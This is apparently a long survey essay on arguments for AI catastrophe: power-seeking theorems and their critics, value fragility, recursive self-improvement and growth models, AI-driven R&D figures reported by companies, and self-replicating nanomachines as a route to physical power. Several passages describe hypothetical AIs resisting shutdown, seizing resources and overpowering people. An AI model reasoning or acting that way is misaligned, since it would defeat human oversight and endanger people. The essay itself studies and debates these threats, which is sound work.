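Carlsmith applies the thesis only to systems that have advanced abilities, make plans using a model of the world, and understand what power over people and things would do for them. The Go program AlphaGo does not qualify, since it models only the board. But even much simpler systems can learn to take control of useful objects. When OpenAI trained AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world, the AIs learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding. This is modest evidence, because the simulated world contained little else worth controlling.

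One objection is that most people do not devote their lives to gaining power, although they can plan and know that power is useful. Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Their restraint may therefore be due more to their circumstances than to their goals, though he accepts that ethics restrains people too.

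Other critics attribute the human desire for power to evolution, which AI systems did not go through. The thesis does not depend on that history, since resources would be useful to an AI whatever its origins. But Carlsmith takes seriously the stronger objection that developers can deliberately train AI systems to avoid seeking power, whereas human evolution involved no such effort. He doubts that this training would be easy, because the system would have to plan skilfully towards a bad goal while consistently ignoring some of the best ways to reach it. He also lists this part of the argument among those most likely to mislead, because people might use words like "planning" in a weak sense at one step and a strong sense at another.

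### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their results and criticises the conclusions people draw from them. The agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward, and it values later rewards less than earlier ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power it has in state *s* is

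Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here *V\**(*s*) is the total reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards if it acted as well as possible, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the agent might care about, and the fraction at the front keeps the figure finite when γ is close to 1. An agent is powerful in this sense if it is well placed to pursue many different goals.

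"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state with more options gives the agent at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. "Most" here means that if any assignment of rewards to states is shuffled in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the state with more options as will favour the state with fewer.

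Suppose a patient agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with three states, any of which it can stay in forever. If four different rewards are assigned at random, one to being switched off and one to each state in the room, being switched off gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of cases, the agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems do not prove it.

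Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs much more than this. He separates three claims:

- Some things, such as money, would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would actually pursue those things.
- Many agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI could find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity to get it.

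He also objects that the theorems depend on how one counts states. Suppose designers replaced the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent could never return. If Dreamland had 97 states and the room had three, a random assignment of rewards would put the highest one in Dreamland 97% of the time. If agents behaved this way, designers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But counting states is a poor guide to what a clever agent will do if it would see that the 97 states were all much the same.

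This is a strong objection to the counting, but it doesn't affect the informal reason for avoiding shutdown. An AI that wants to discover antibiotics can't do so when it is off, no matter how many states count as "off".

Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffling an agent's values is a poor way to learn which values it is likely to have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Many ways of shuffling his values would make him favour robbery or murder, but that does not mean he was lucky to turn out otherwise, because his upbringing and moral learning did not pick his values at random. He expects that a superintelligent AI with reasonably good training would not need much luck to avoid such values either. The two sides disagree about whether training can be relied on to do this, and the theorems cannot settle the disagreement because they do not model training.

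### When the pull of power is strongest

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. Tarsney's agents make a series of choices, some followed by chance events, and always choose the option with the highest expected utility. His only assumptions about their goals are that the agents are not indifferent between all outcomes, that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one they favour, and that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance. He counts an agent as having more power when it can choose from a wider range of "lotteries", which are sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He gives four precise definitions of "wider".

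| Situation A gives more power than B if… | An agent with random goals, offered A or B, will choose A… |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | More often than B |
| A extends the range of lotteries in B in every direction | Almost certainly |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others, once one swaps some outcomes for others | At least as often as B |
| A extends the range in B in every direction, once one swaps some outcomes for others | More often than B |

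These results help explain several items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually bring about the same outcome as its destruction by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Free information never reduces an agent's choices, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to do in every such case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with all the others will take the first option, since it can then rule out the one it hates. An agent that likes only one outcome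 will take the second, because a 25% chance is better than one in nine. So neither option gives more power in a sense that both agents would care about.

The problem largely disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximises expected utility, absolute power is at least as good as any alternative, and power close to absolute is nearly as attractive. The thesis may predict little in a world where even the strongest agents face serious rivals. The argument's premises about power and goals are connected, because an AI has more reason to seek power when it has a good chance of gaining nearly all of it.

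Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Developers choose how to train them, and an AI might have an aversion to seeking power that outweighs power's usefulness to it. He also notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will accept whatever topping anyone suggests, they all have absolute power over the order. They lose that power once they want different toppings and stop deferring to each other.

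### How large a flaw has to be

Almost any imperfect goal is misaligned to some degree. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Hardly anyone would expect such an AI to end civilization. The argument is therefore incomplete without an account of which flaws become catastrophic as power grows.

In *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one could leave the future worthless, though he does not claim this of every dimension. In one of his examples, a mind without boredom repeats the same experience forever, and each repetition feels new. In another, an agent shares every human value except the value of conscious experience. It might make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such an agent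 is possible.

Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning in a later essay, *An even deeper atheism*. A flawed goal may closely match a good one in ordinary cases, but a powerful agent searches far beyond those cases and finds strange possibilities where the two may not match at all. The outcome that scores highest on the flawed goal may then be no better for people than one picked at random. People call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because it still needs an account of when and why the match breaks down.

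In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replies that small differences in values may not be catastrophic. As Carlsmith reports, she also points out that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of small difference. Removing consciousness altogether, for example, would change a life greatly even though it is a small change to a list of values.

The worked example partly supports both sides. Suppose now that the agent has unlimited power and that its goal does include the resource, but with a weight other than the correct value of 2.

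| Weight the agent gives to the resource | Units it converts | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 11.94 |
| 1 | 50 | 11.77 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 8.95 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 4.61 |
| 0 | As many as it can | Falls without limit |

Halving the weight reduces people's welfare very little, and giving the agent more power doesn't increase the loss, because the agent now has its own reason to stop. This supports Grace. But a designer could easily make another mistake in the same formula that looks minor. If the agent gave the resource the correct weight but valued the hundredth unit of product as much as the first, it would leave people with only 2 units, and welfare would be 5.98.

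The kind of flaw therefore matters as well as its size. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which tested nine flawed goals on trained agents, separates goals that give the right things the wrong weight from goals that measure something in only part of the area that matters. For example, a traffic system that measures delays only on roads with sensors might reduce the measured delays by sending cars down roads without sensors. An agent that gives delays the wrong weight still has some reason to prevent them, but this system has no reason to prevent delays on the roads it doesn't measure.

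*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that valuing a means as if it were an end can also do great damage. In its main example, an agent can reach a goal with a very large reward, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal gives a reward of 100 once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If the designers mistakenly give a reward of 1 per step for waiting in a state on the way to the goal, the agent will earn more by staying there forever than by reaching the goal.

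Thorstad doubts that real flaws will be large enough to be dangerous. He argues that an AI would have to care far too little about humanity losing control, or value something else so much that it outweighed this concern. He accepts that designers can badly misspecify a simple goal when they must write it as a formula, but argues that language models understand a great deal about morality and about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

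A chatbot's statement about what it would do is weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do, since an agent with bad goals could give the same answer. Carlsmith had already argued that the main difficulty is getting an AI to pursue what people want for its own sake, rather than getting it to understand them. A capable AI will probably understand what people want whether or not it cares, just as a good fraudster understands his victims. Thorstad's point weakens the older picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but it applies less to an AI that understands the instruction and wants something else.

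In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. They think current alignment methods are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe, but they do not discuss in detail how hard the problem is. A reader who agreed with them could still be unsure how often a small flaw would be fatal.

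### Goals that are limited or easy to satisfy

The agent's goal in the worked example has no upper limit. If the goal were instead to make 20 units of product and then stop, welfare would be 11.81, close to the best possible, however much power the agent had. This goal still depends only on the product, but it appears not to become dangerous as power grows.

An agent might still use its spare power to make sure it had succeeded. It could count the 20 units again, guard them against thieves, or disable anyone who might take them away. Tarsney argues that agents that are easy to please care little about improving on a good outcome, but particularly want the power to protect themselves against the few outcomes they consider bad. If being switched off were one of those outcomes, even an agent with modest aims could have reason to resist people. Whether it would resist depends on how much certainty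 it wanted and how much it would sacrifice to get it, so a designer would need to limit the agent's effort as well as its output.

Grace grants part of this, writing in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* that maximising utility seems to lead quickly to an interest in controlling "literally everything", at least for many goals. But she is describing agents that maximise utility, which designers may not have to build.

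An AI also needn't share all of people's values to be safe. Carlsmith points out that a cleaning robot doesn't need to know people's views on politics or romance. It could shut itself down or ask someone for guidance whenever it met a situation its designers had not planned for. He therefore asks how the actual system, with its actual abilities, would behave in any situation it could physically meet, rather than what it would do with unlimited power, a test that Yudkowsky has proposed. A robot might pass Carlsmith's test but fail Yudkowsky's, and it would then be safe only as long as no one, including the robot, greatly increased its power without checking its goals again.

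### Whether a person would be safe with the same power

Carlsmith applies the argument to people with unlimited power. If any small difference in values becomes disastrous when a powerful enough agent acts on it, then small differences between people's values should be disastrous too. Each person, given enough power, would threaten everyone else the way the paperclip-making AI threatens humanity.

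People disagree about some of the values that Yudkowsky considers essential. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a future in which people repeat the best experiences forever, or live inside machines that simulate a happy life. He also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Both would give money to a hospital today, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it to be empty. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, and an all-powerful egoist would threaten everyone else.

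One hopeful reply is that people would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption that no one has yet defended. But he thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, both in sparing other people's lives and in making the future pleasant to live in. If so, small differences in values are not always disastrous, and an AI whose values were roughly as close to ours as another person's might not be disastrous either. Nobody knows whether training will bring an AI that close, and an AI lacks the bodies, genes and ways of growing up that people have in common.

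If most people would also be unsafe with unchecked power, the problem is not limited to machines. Hardly anyone could be trusted to rearrange the whole universe with no one able to object, and Carlsmith is wary of judging either people or AIs by that standard.

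## How an AI could increase its own abilities

An AI with a misaligned goal but little power would pose little danger. The argument therefore depends on an AI being able to gain far more power than people have. The best-known proposal for how this could happen is that the AI could increase its own abilities. In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved systems make the next improvements. The AI would still have to turn its ability into physical power, which is a separate problem.

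### What software can do that a mind cannot

An AI's owners can make it think faster by moving it to better hardware. Human neurons, by contrast, fire at most several hundred times a second, and nobody can replace them with faster ones. But extra chips speed up a single copy of a language model only to a point, because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

An AI with extra chips can always run more copies of itself. Each copy starts with everything the original learned, but also with the original's blind spots, so asking ten copies to check an X-ray is less useful than asking ten doctors.

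Developers can also edit a trained AI by changing the numbers that make it up. They can test the result and go back to the old version if the new one is worse. Once a change works in one copy, they can apply it to all the others the same day.

Redesign goes further and changes the system's structure, the way it learns or the data it learns from. It usually means training a successor from scratch, which takes months and a lot of computing power. An AI that cared about its goals would also have to make sure its successor shared them, which is the same problem human developers face.

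An AI could do more work of the same quality by running faster or copying itself, and it could improve the quality by editing or redesigning itself. People hope or fear that each method will help with the others, because many fast copies could work on the next design.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

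Good's definition implies that the first machine could design a better one, but it doesn't imply an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor with 10 more units of ability, which designs one with 5 more, and each later gain is half the previous one. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but the total gain never reaches 20 units.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the later steps as the main open question. He calls it the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability an AI gains by using its ability to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new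 neutron on average, and grows if each leads to more than one.

Fermi's team raised the reactor's neutron multiplication factor to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring the factor to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could approach the threshold safely because he had calculated where it was. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, though he does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

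He describes three ways things could go:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power. Millions of copies of a great mathematician would achieve only slightly more than one, and life would go on much as before.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up the economy gradually. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the world's progress, and people have some chance to react.
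- In an "intelligence explosion", an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on other computers, and so becomes much more able before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

One argument for an intelligence explosion rests partly on human evolution, which did not need ten times as long to produce each new advance in intelligence. People have also made all their discoveries since the invention of farming without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, and an AI could do both to itself. This evidence gives the argument some support, but evolution and engineering search for improvements in very different ways, so an advance that was easy for evolution might be hard for engineers.

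### A simple model of growth

A short equation shows why the returns matter so much:

dI/dt = c × I^k

Here *I* is the AI's ability, d*I*/d*t* is how fast it rises, *c* sets the overall pace and *k* measures the returns. When *k* is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast. With a smaller *k* it improves less than twice as fast, and with a larger *k* more than twice as fast. The table gives the AI's ability if *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 1.

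| Time | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | No finite value |

When *k* is 0.5, each doubling of ability takes about 41% longer than the one before. When *k* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *k* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

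No real process follows the last curve to its end. An AI needs chips, electricity and time to run experiments, and *k* will fall as these run short. But the curve could describe part of the process, and in the table ability rises 25-fold between times 1.5 and 1.9. The early part of each curve is a poor guide to the rest. The first doubling takes 0.83 units of time when *k* is 0.5 and 0.59 when it is 1.5, a difference that would be hard to notice in practice.

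Yudkowsky's fizzle corresponds to a *k* well below 1, his combustion to a *k* of about 1 and his explosion to a *k* above it. (The reactor's figure of 1.0006 is a different quantity. A reactor that stays just above its threshold grows exponentially, as the model does when *k* is exactly 1.)

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses equations of this kind. Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, objects to them in his review of the book, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. He argues that they treat intelligence as a single number that can rise almost without end, and that Bostrom's expectation of rapid progress depends on this assumption. Processing speed and memory can be measured and increased in this way, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence.

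*k* means nothing until someone says how to measure *I*. For example, on a scale that goes up one point each time ability doubles, exponential growth looks like a straight line. Economists can avoid part of the problem by choosing something they can measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the efficiency of AI algorithms, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train a system of the same ability.

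### Hundreds of millions of copies

An AI could also become more powerful by running as many copies, even if no copy were smarter than the original. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky estimated on his blog Cold Takes how many copies of the first human-level AI its makers could run. He assumed that the AI could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, that training it would take 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each.

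That is more than a thousand times as many workers as Google employs, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money, rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. None of this requires superintelligence, because each copy needs only the skills of a good employee. But the AI must be able to do all of a remote worker's job, because if it can't do one step, every copy will get stuck there.

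The estimate measures total work. The number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long the training took. If it took 100 days, the same machines could run more than a billion copies at once.

The ratio of the computing power needed to train a model to the computing power needed to run it matters more, and today's language models suggest a much lower figure. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token the model learns from, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The computing power used for training could therefore process about three times as many tokens as the model learned from. Suppose a model learned from 30 trillion tokens, and a year of skilled work takes 100 million. The computing power used for training would then be enough for 900,000 years of work, less than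 1/300 of Karnofsky's estimate. The assumed 100 million could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since AI agents use far more tokens when they read long files and reason at length.

Developers own much more hardware than the final training run uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments. A company could run perhaps ten times as many copies of an AI if it gave up those experiments, but the copies might need the experiments to make any progress.

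Karnofsky's main point holds even if the number of copies is much lower, because 900,000 extra workers would still be several times Google's staff. His comparison with the whole human population is weaker, because an AI with a million copies would have to expand a great deal to rival humanity in numbers, and people might notice.

### Whether speed is enough

Davis also argues that running faster only saves time. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do anything the faster one can, but it takes ten times as long. A beginner at chess who thought for a month about every move would probably still lose to a grandmaster who moved immediately.

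A human-level AI wouldn't necessarily become superintelligent just by running on a bigger computer, but it could work faster, and saving time can be decisive when others are competing or trying to respond. A company that did ten years of research in one year would have products its rivals couldn't match for years, even if they could have made every discovery themselves. Copying the AI also saves time if the work can be split up. A thousand copies can test a thousand designs at once, though they can't do much to speed up an experiment that depends on the result of the one before.

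### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also criticised the power-seeking theorems, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the growth assumptions behind the idea of an intelligence explosion have too little support. He argues that the defences by Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers do not supply enough.

One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. A *Summary* of his paper gives the examples of drug and agricultural research, which have both had rapidly diminishing returns on spending. Even a small decline compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round brings 10% less improvement than the last, the twentieth will bring less than a seventh as much as the first.

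However, progress does not always slow when research gets harder, because the researchers are improving too. Suppose that every time an AI's ability doubles, the next doubling takes twice as much research. If the more able AI does four times as much research in the same time, the next doubling will take half as long as the last. If it does only one and a half times as much, the next doubling will take a third longer. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and farming comes from fields in which discoveries did not make the researchers smarter, so it is little guide to how much faster a more able AI would do research. He can fairly reply that nobody has measured this either, and that those who predict an explosion ought to measure it.

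His other main reason is bottlenecks. The slowest part of a process limits its overall speed, so even if AI speeds up most of AI research, the rest might still hold it back. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and further improvements to the same process will achieve almost nothing.

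Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent agent looks for ways round an obstacle. An AI that was short of chips, for example, might write more efficient software or use someone else's computers. How well this works depends on whether anything can replace the scarce input. Researchers have studied whether more labour can make up for fewer computer experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They also cite evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly when developers also use more computing power. If so, a burst of new ideas might not help much until someone had built more data centres.

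The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* grants that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could change AI systems' abilities quickly enough to affect safety. The argument about misaligned goals requires only this more modest claim, provided that the change is large enough.

### What AI companies report about their own research

AI systems now do some of the work of building AI systems. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Bloomberg, September 2026) that several companies are deliberately pursuing recursive self-improvement. Most of the evidence of their progress comes from the companies themselves, which have products to sell.

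Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI.

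Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, assessed an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which also warns that well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind are difficult to get. People's impressions can be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2025 study that found AI tools made software developers less productive.

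Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same code, which trains a small AI, run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that real training would not speed up nearly as much.

In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

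Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, but it is still much worse than researchers' judgement at its best.

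In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

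These figures are also self-reported. Anthropic based them on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up progress. If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads, and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to remove half of the total time. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

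AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it, so the absence of fully autonomous research is only partly reassuring. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this possible speed-up.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They distinguish this from an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time, and from full automation, which could happen without progress speeding up if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

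In the growth model, progress accelerates if making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Better algorithms can make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they also produce more able AI systems, which do more research. In industries from farming to computer chips, the first effect alone has fallen well short of what acceleration would require, so the AI systems' research would have to make up the difference.

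To estimate whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI systems into one score. They reason as follows:

1. The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so 1% more effort has gone with about 1% more efficiency.
2. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
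3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, which is about 15% for each full point.

Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI gave researchers no help at the start of that period and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported by the end, research effort grew by about 9% per point. At 15% per point, it would have grown more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger. For example, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

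They call the calculation very rough, and changing one input can reverse its result. If the efficiency of algorithms grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one of the estimates they list has it, and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and 9% would be above it. But the 9% is probably too high, since it relies on what staff believed about their own productivity and treats their engineering work as all of research. Companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

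*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar threshold with a different model. It uses the ratio of how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research to how quickly that research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of systems to the next. More money and chips can speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress does not prove that AI is causing it. A ratio just above 1 might go unnoticed for some time.

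The time it takes to build each new generation limits how fast the effects can grow. If the ratio is 1.5 and a generation takes six months, the effects can grow by at most 50% every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however quickly the research goes. Burtsev also shows that the ratio will fall below 1 again as an approach to AI nears its limits, unless someone finds a better one. Growth could therefore follow the steepest curve in the growth model for a while and then fall below it.

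In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His estimate is compatible with the study's because an AI could build a successor that was only slightly better.

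The acceleration might also be limited to some abilities. AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster or proving theorems, and Cunningham and colleagues think these abilities are likely to start improving rapidly before broader ones do. AI could then keep getting better at the easily scored parts of AI research while improving much more slowly at persuading people, running a business or planning for unfamiliar events. An AI that set out to overpower people would need these slower-improving abilities too.

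## Molecular manufacturing as a source of physical power

To stop depending on people, an AI would need machines that could replace their labour. Molecular manufacturing seemed to offer a way to get them. A microscopic machine that could copy itself, and whose copies could do the same, could multiply into tonnes of equipment without the AI having to persuade or pay anyone.

### Drexler's replicator

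Ordinary chemistry mixes ingredients and relies on molecules bumping into each other at random. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* proposed a machine called an assembler, which would instead hold each molecule in a chosen position until it bonded there. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his description of a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, a tape that carries the instructions, and conveyors that bring in molecules for fuel and for building.

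A replicator would need several such arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler estimated the total at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. He based the arm's speed, a million atoms per second, partly on fast enzymes, which process almost a million molecules per second. At that speed, assembling a billion atoms would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

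One replicator working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies would make copies too, so the number of replicators after *t* seconds would be

N = 2^(t / 1,000).

Ten hours allows 36 doublings, which would turn one replicator into 2^36, or more than 68 billion. Drexler added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. That weight is easy to check if they are made of carbon. A carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10^−26 kg, so a replicator of a billion atoms would weigh about 2 × 10^−17 kg.

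| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 7 × 10^10 | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | About 65 | 5 × 10^19 | 1 tonne |
| 28 hours | 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 25 billion tonnes |
| 38 hours | About 138 | 3 × 10^41 | The mass of the Earth |

After ten hours, the 68 billion replicators would still weigh less than a mosquito. They would not form a visible heap for most of the first day, and half of the tonne would appear in the final 17 minutes.

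Copying times depend on the design. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, J. Storrs Hall estimated that a simple system would need about 28 hours to copy itself, a hundred times as long as Drexler's. Making enough copies to manufacture products of ordinary size would take 60 generations, or 69 days. That is still fast compared with existing industry. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a typical industrial park or machine shop takes months to a year to produce its own equivalent, so growing a millionfold would take between 2 and 20 years. With a copying time of 1,000 seconds, the same growth would take less than six hours.

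Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Freitas and Merkle plotted 126 species and nine machines or designs for machines, and fitted the line

copying time in seconds = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4),

where *M* is the mass in kilograms. For Drexler's replicator, the formula gives about 1,200 seconds, close to his own figure. His estimate is therefore not extravagant for something so small. But nearly all the points on the plot are living things, and they can't show that a machine built on different principles would keep up with them.

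### Materials, energy and heat

The last row of the table could never happen, because growth can be exponential only while supplies keep up with it. Suppose that building a kilogram of replicators uses 100 megajoules, a figure from Drexler's later work. Converting the whole Earth into replicators would use as much energy as the planet receives from sunlight in about 110 million years, and the final doubling would need nearly 800 times the power output of the Sun. Even the final doubling on the way to one tonne would need about 50 megawatts, the output of a small power station.

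*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examines how far runaway replicators could spread. Drexler had warned in 1986 that tough, fast-spreading replicators could reduce the living world to dust in days, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Freitas concentrated on replicators that feed on living things, which contain both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock has about a thousandth as much carbon by weight and hardly any usable energy.

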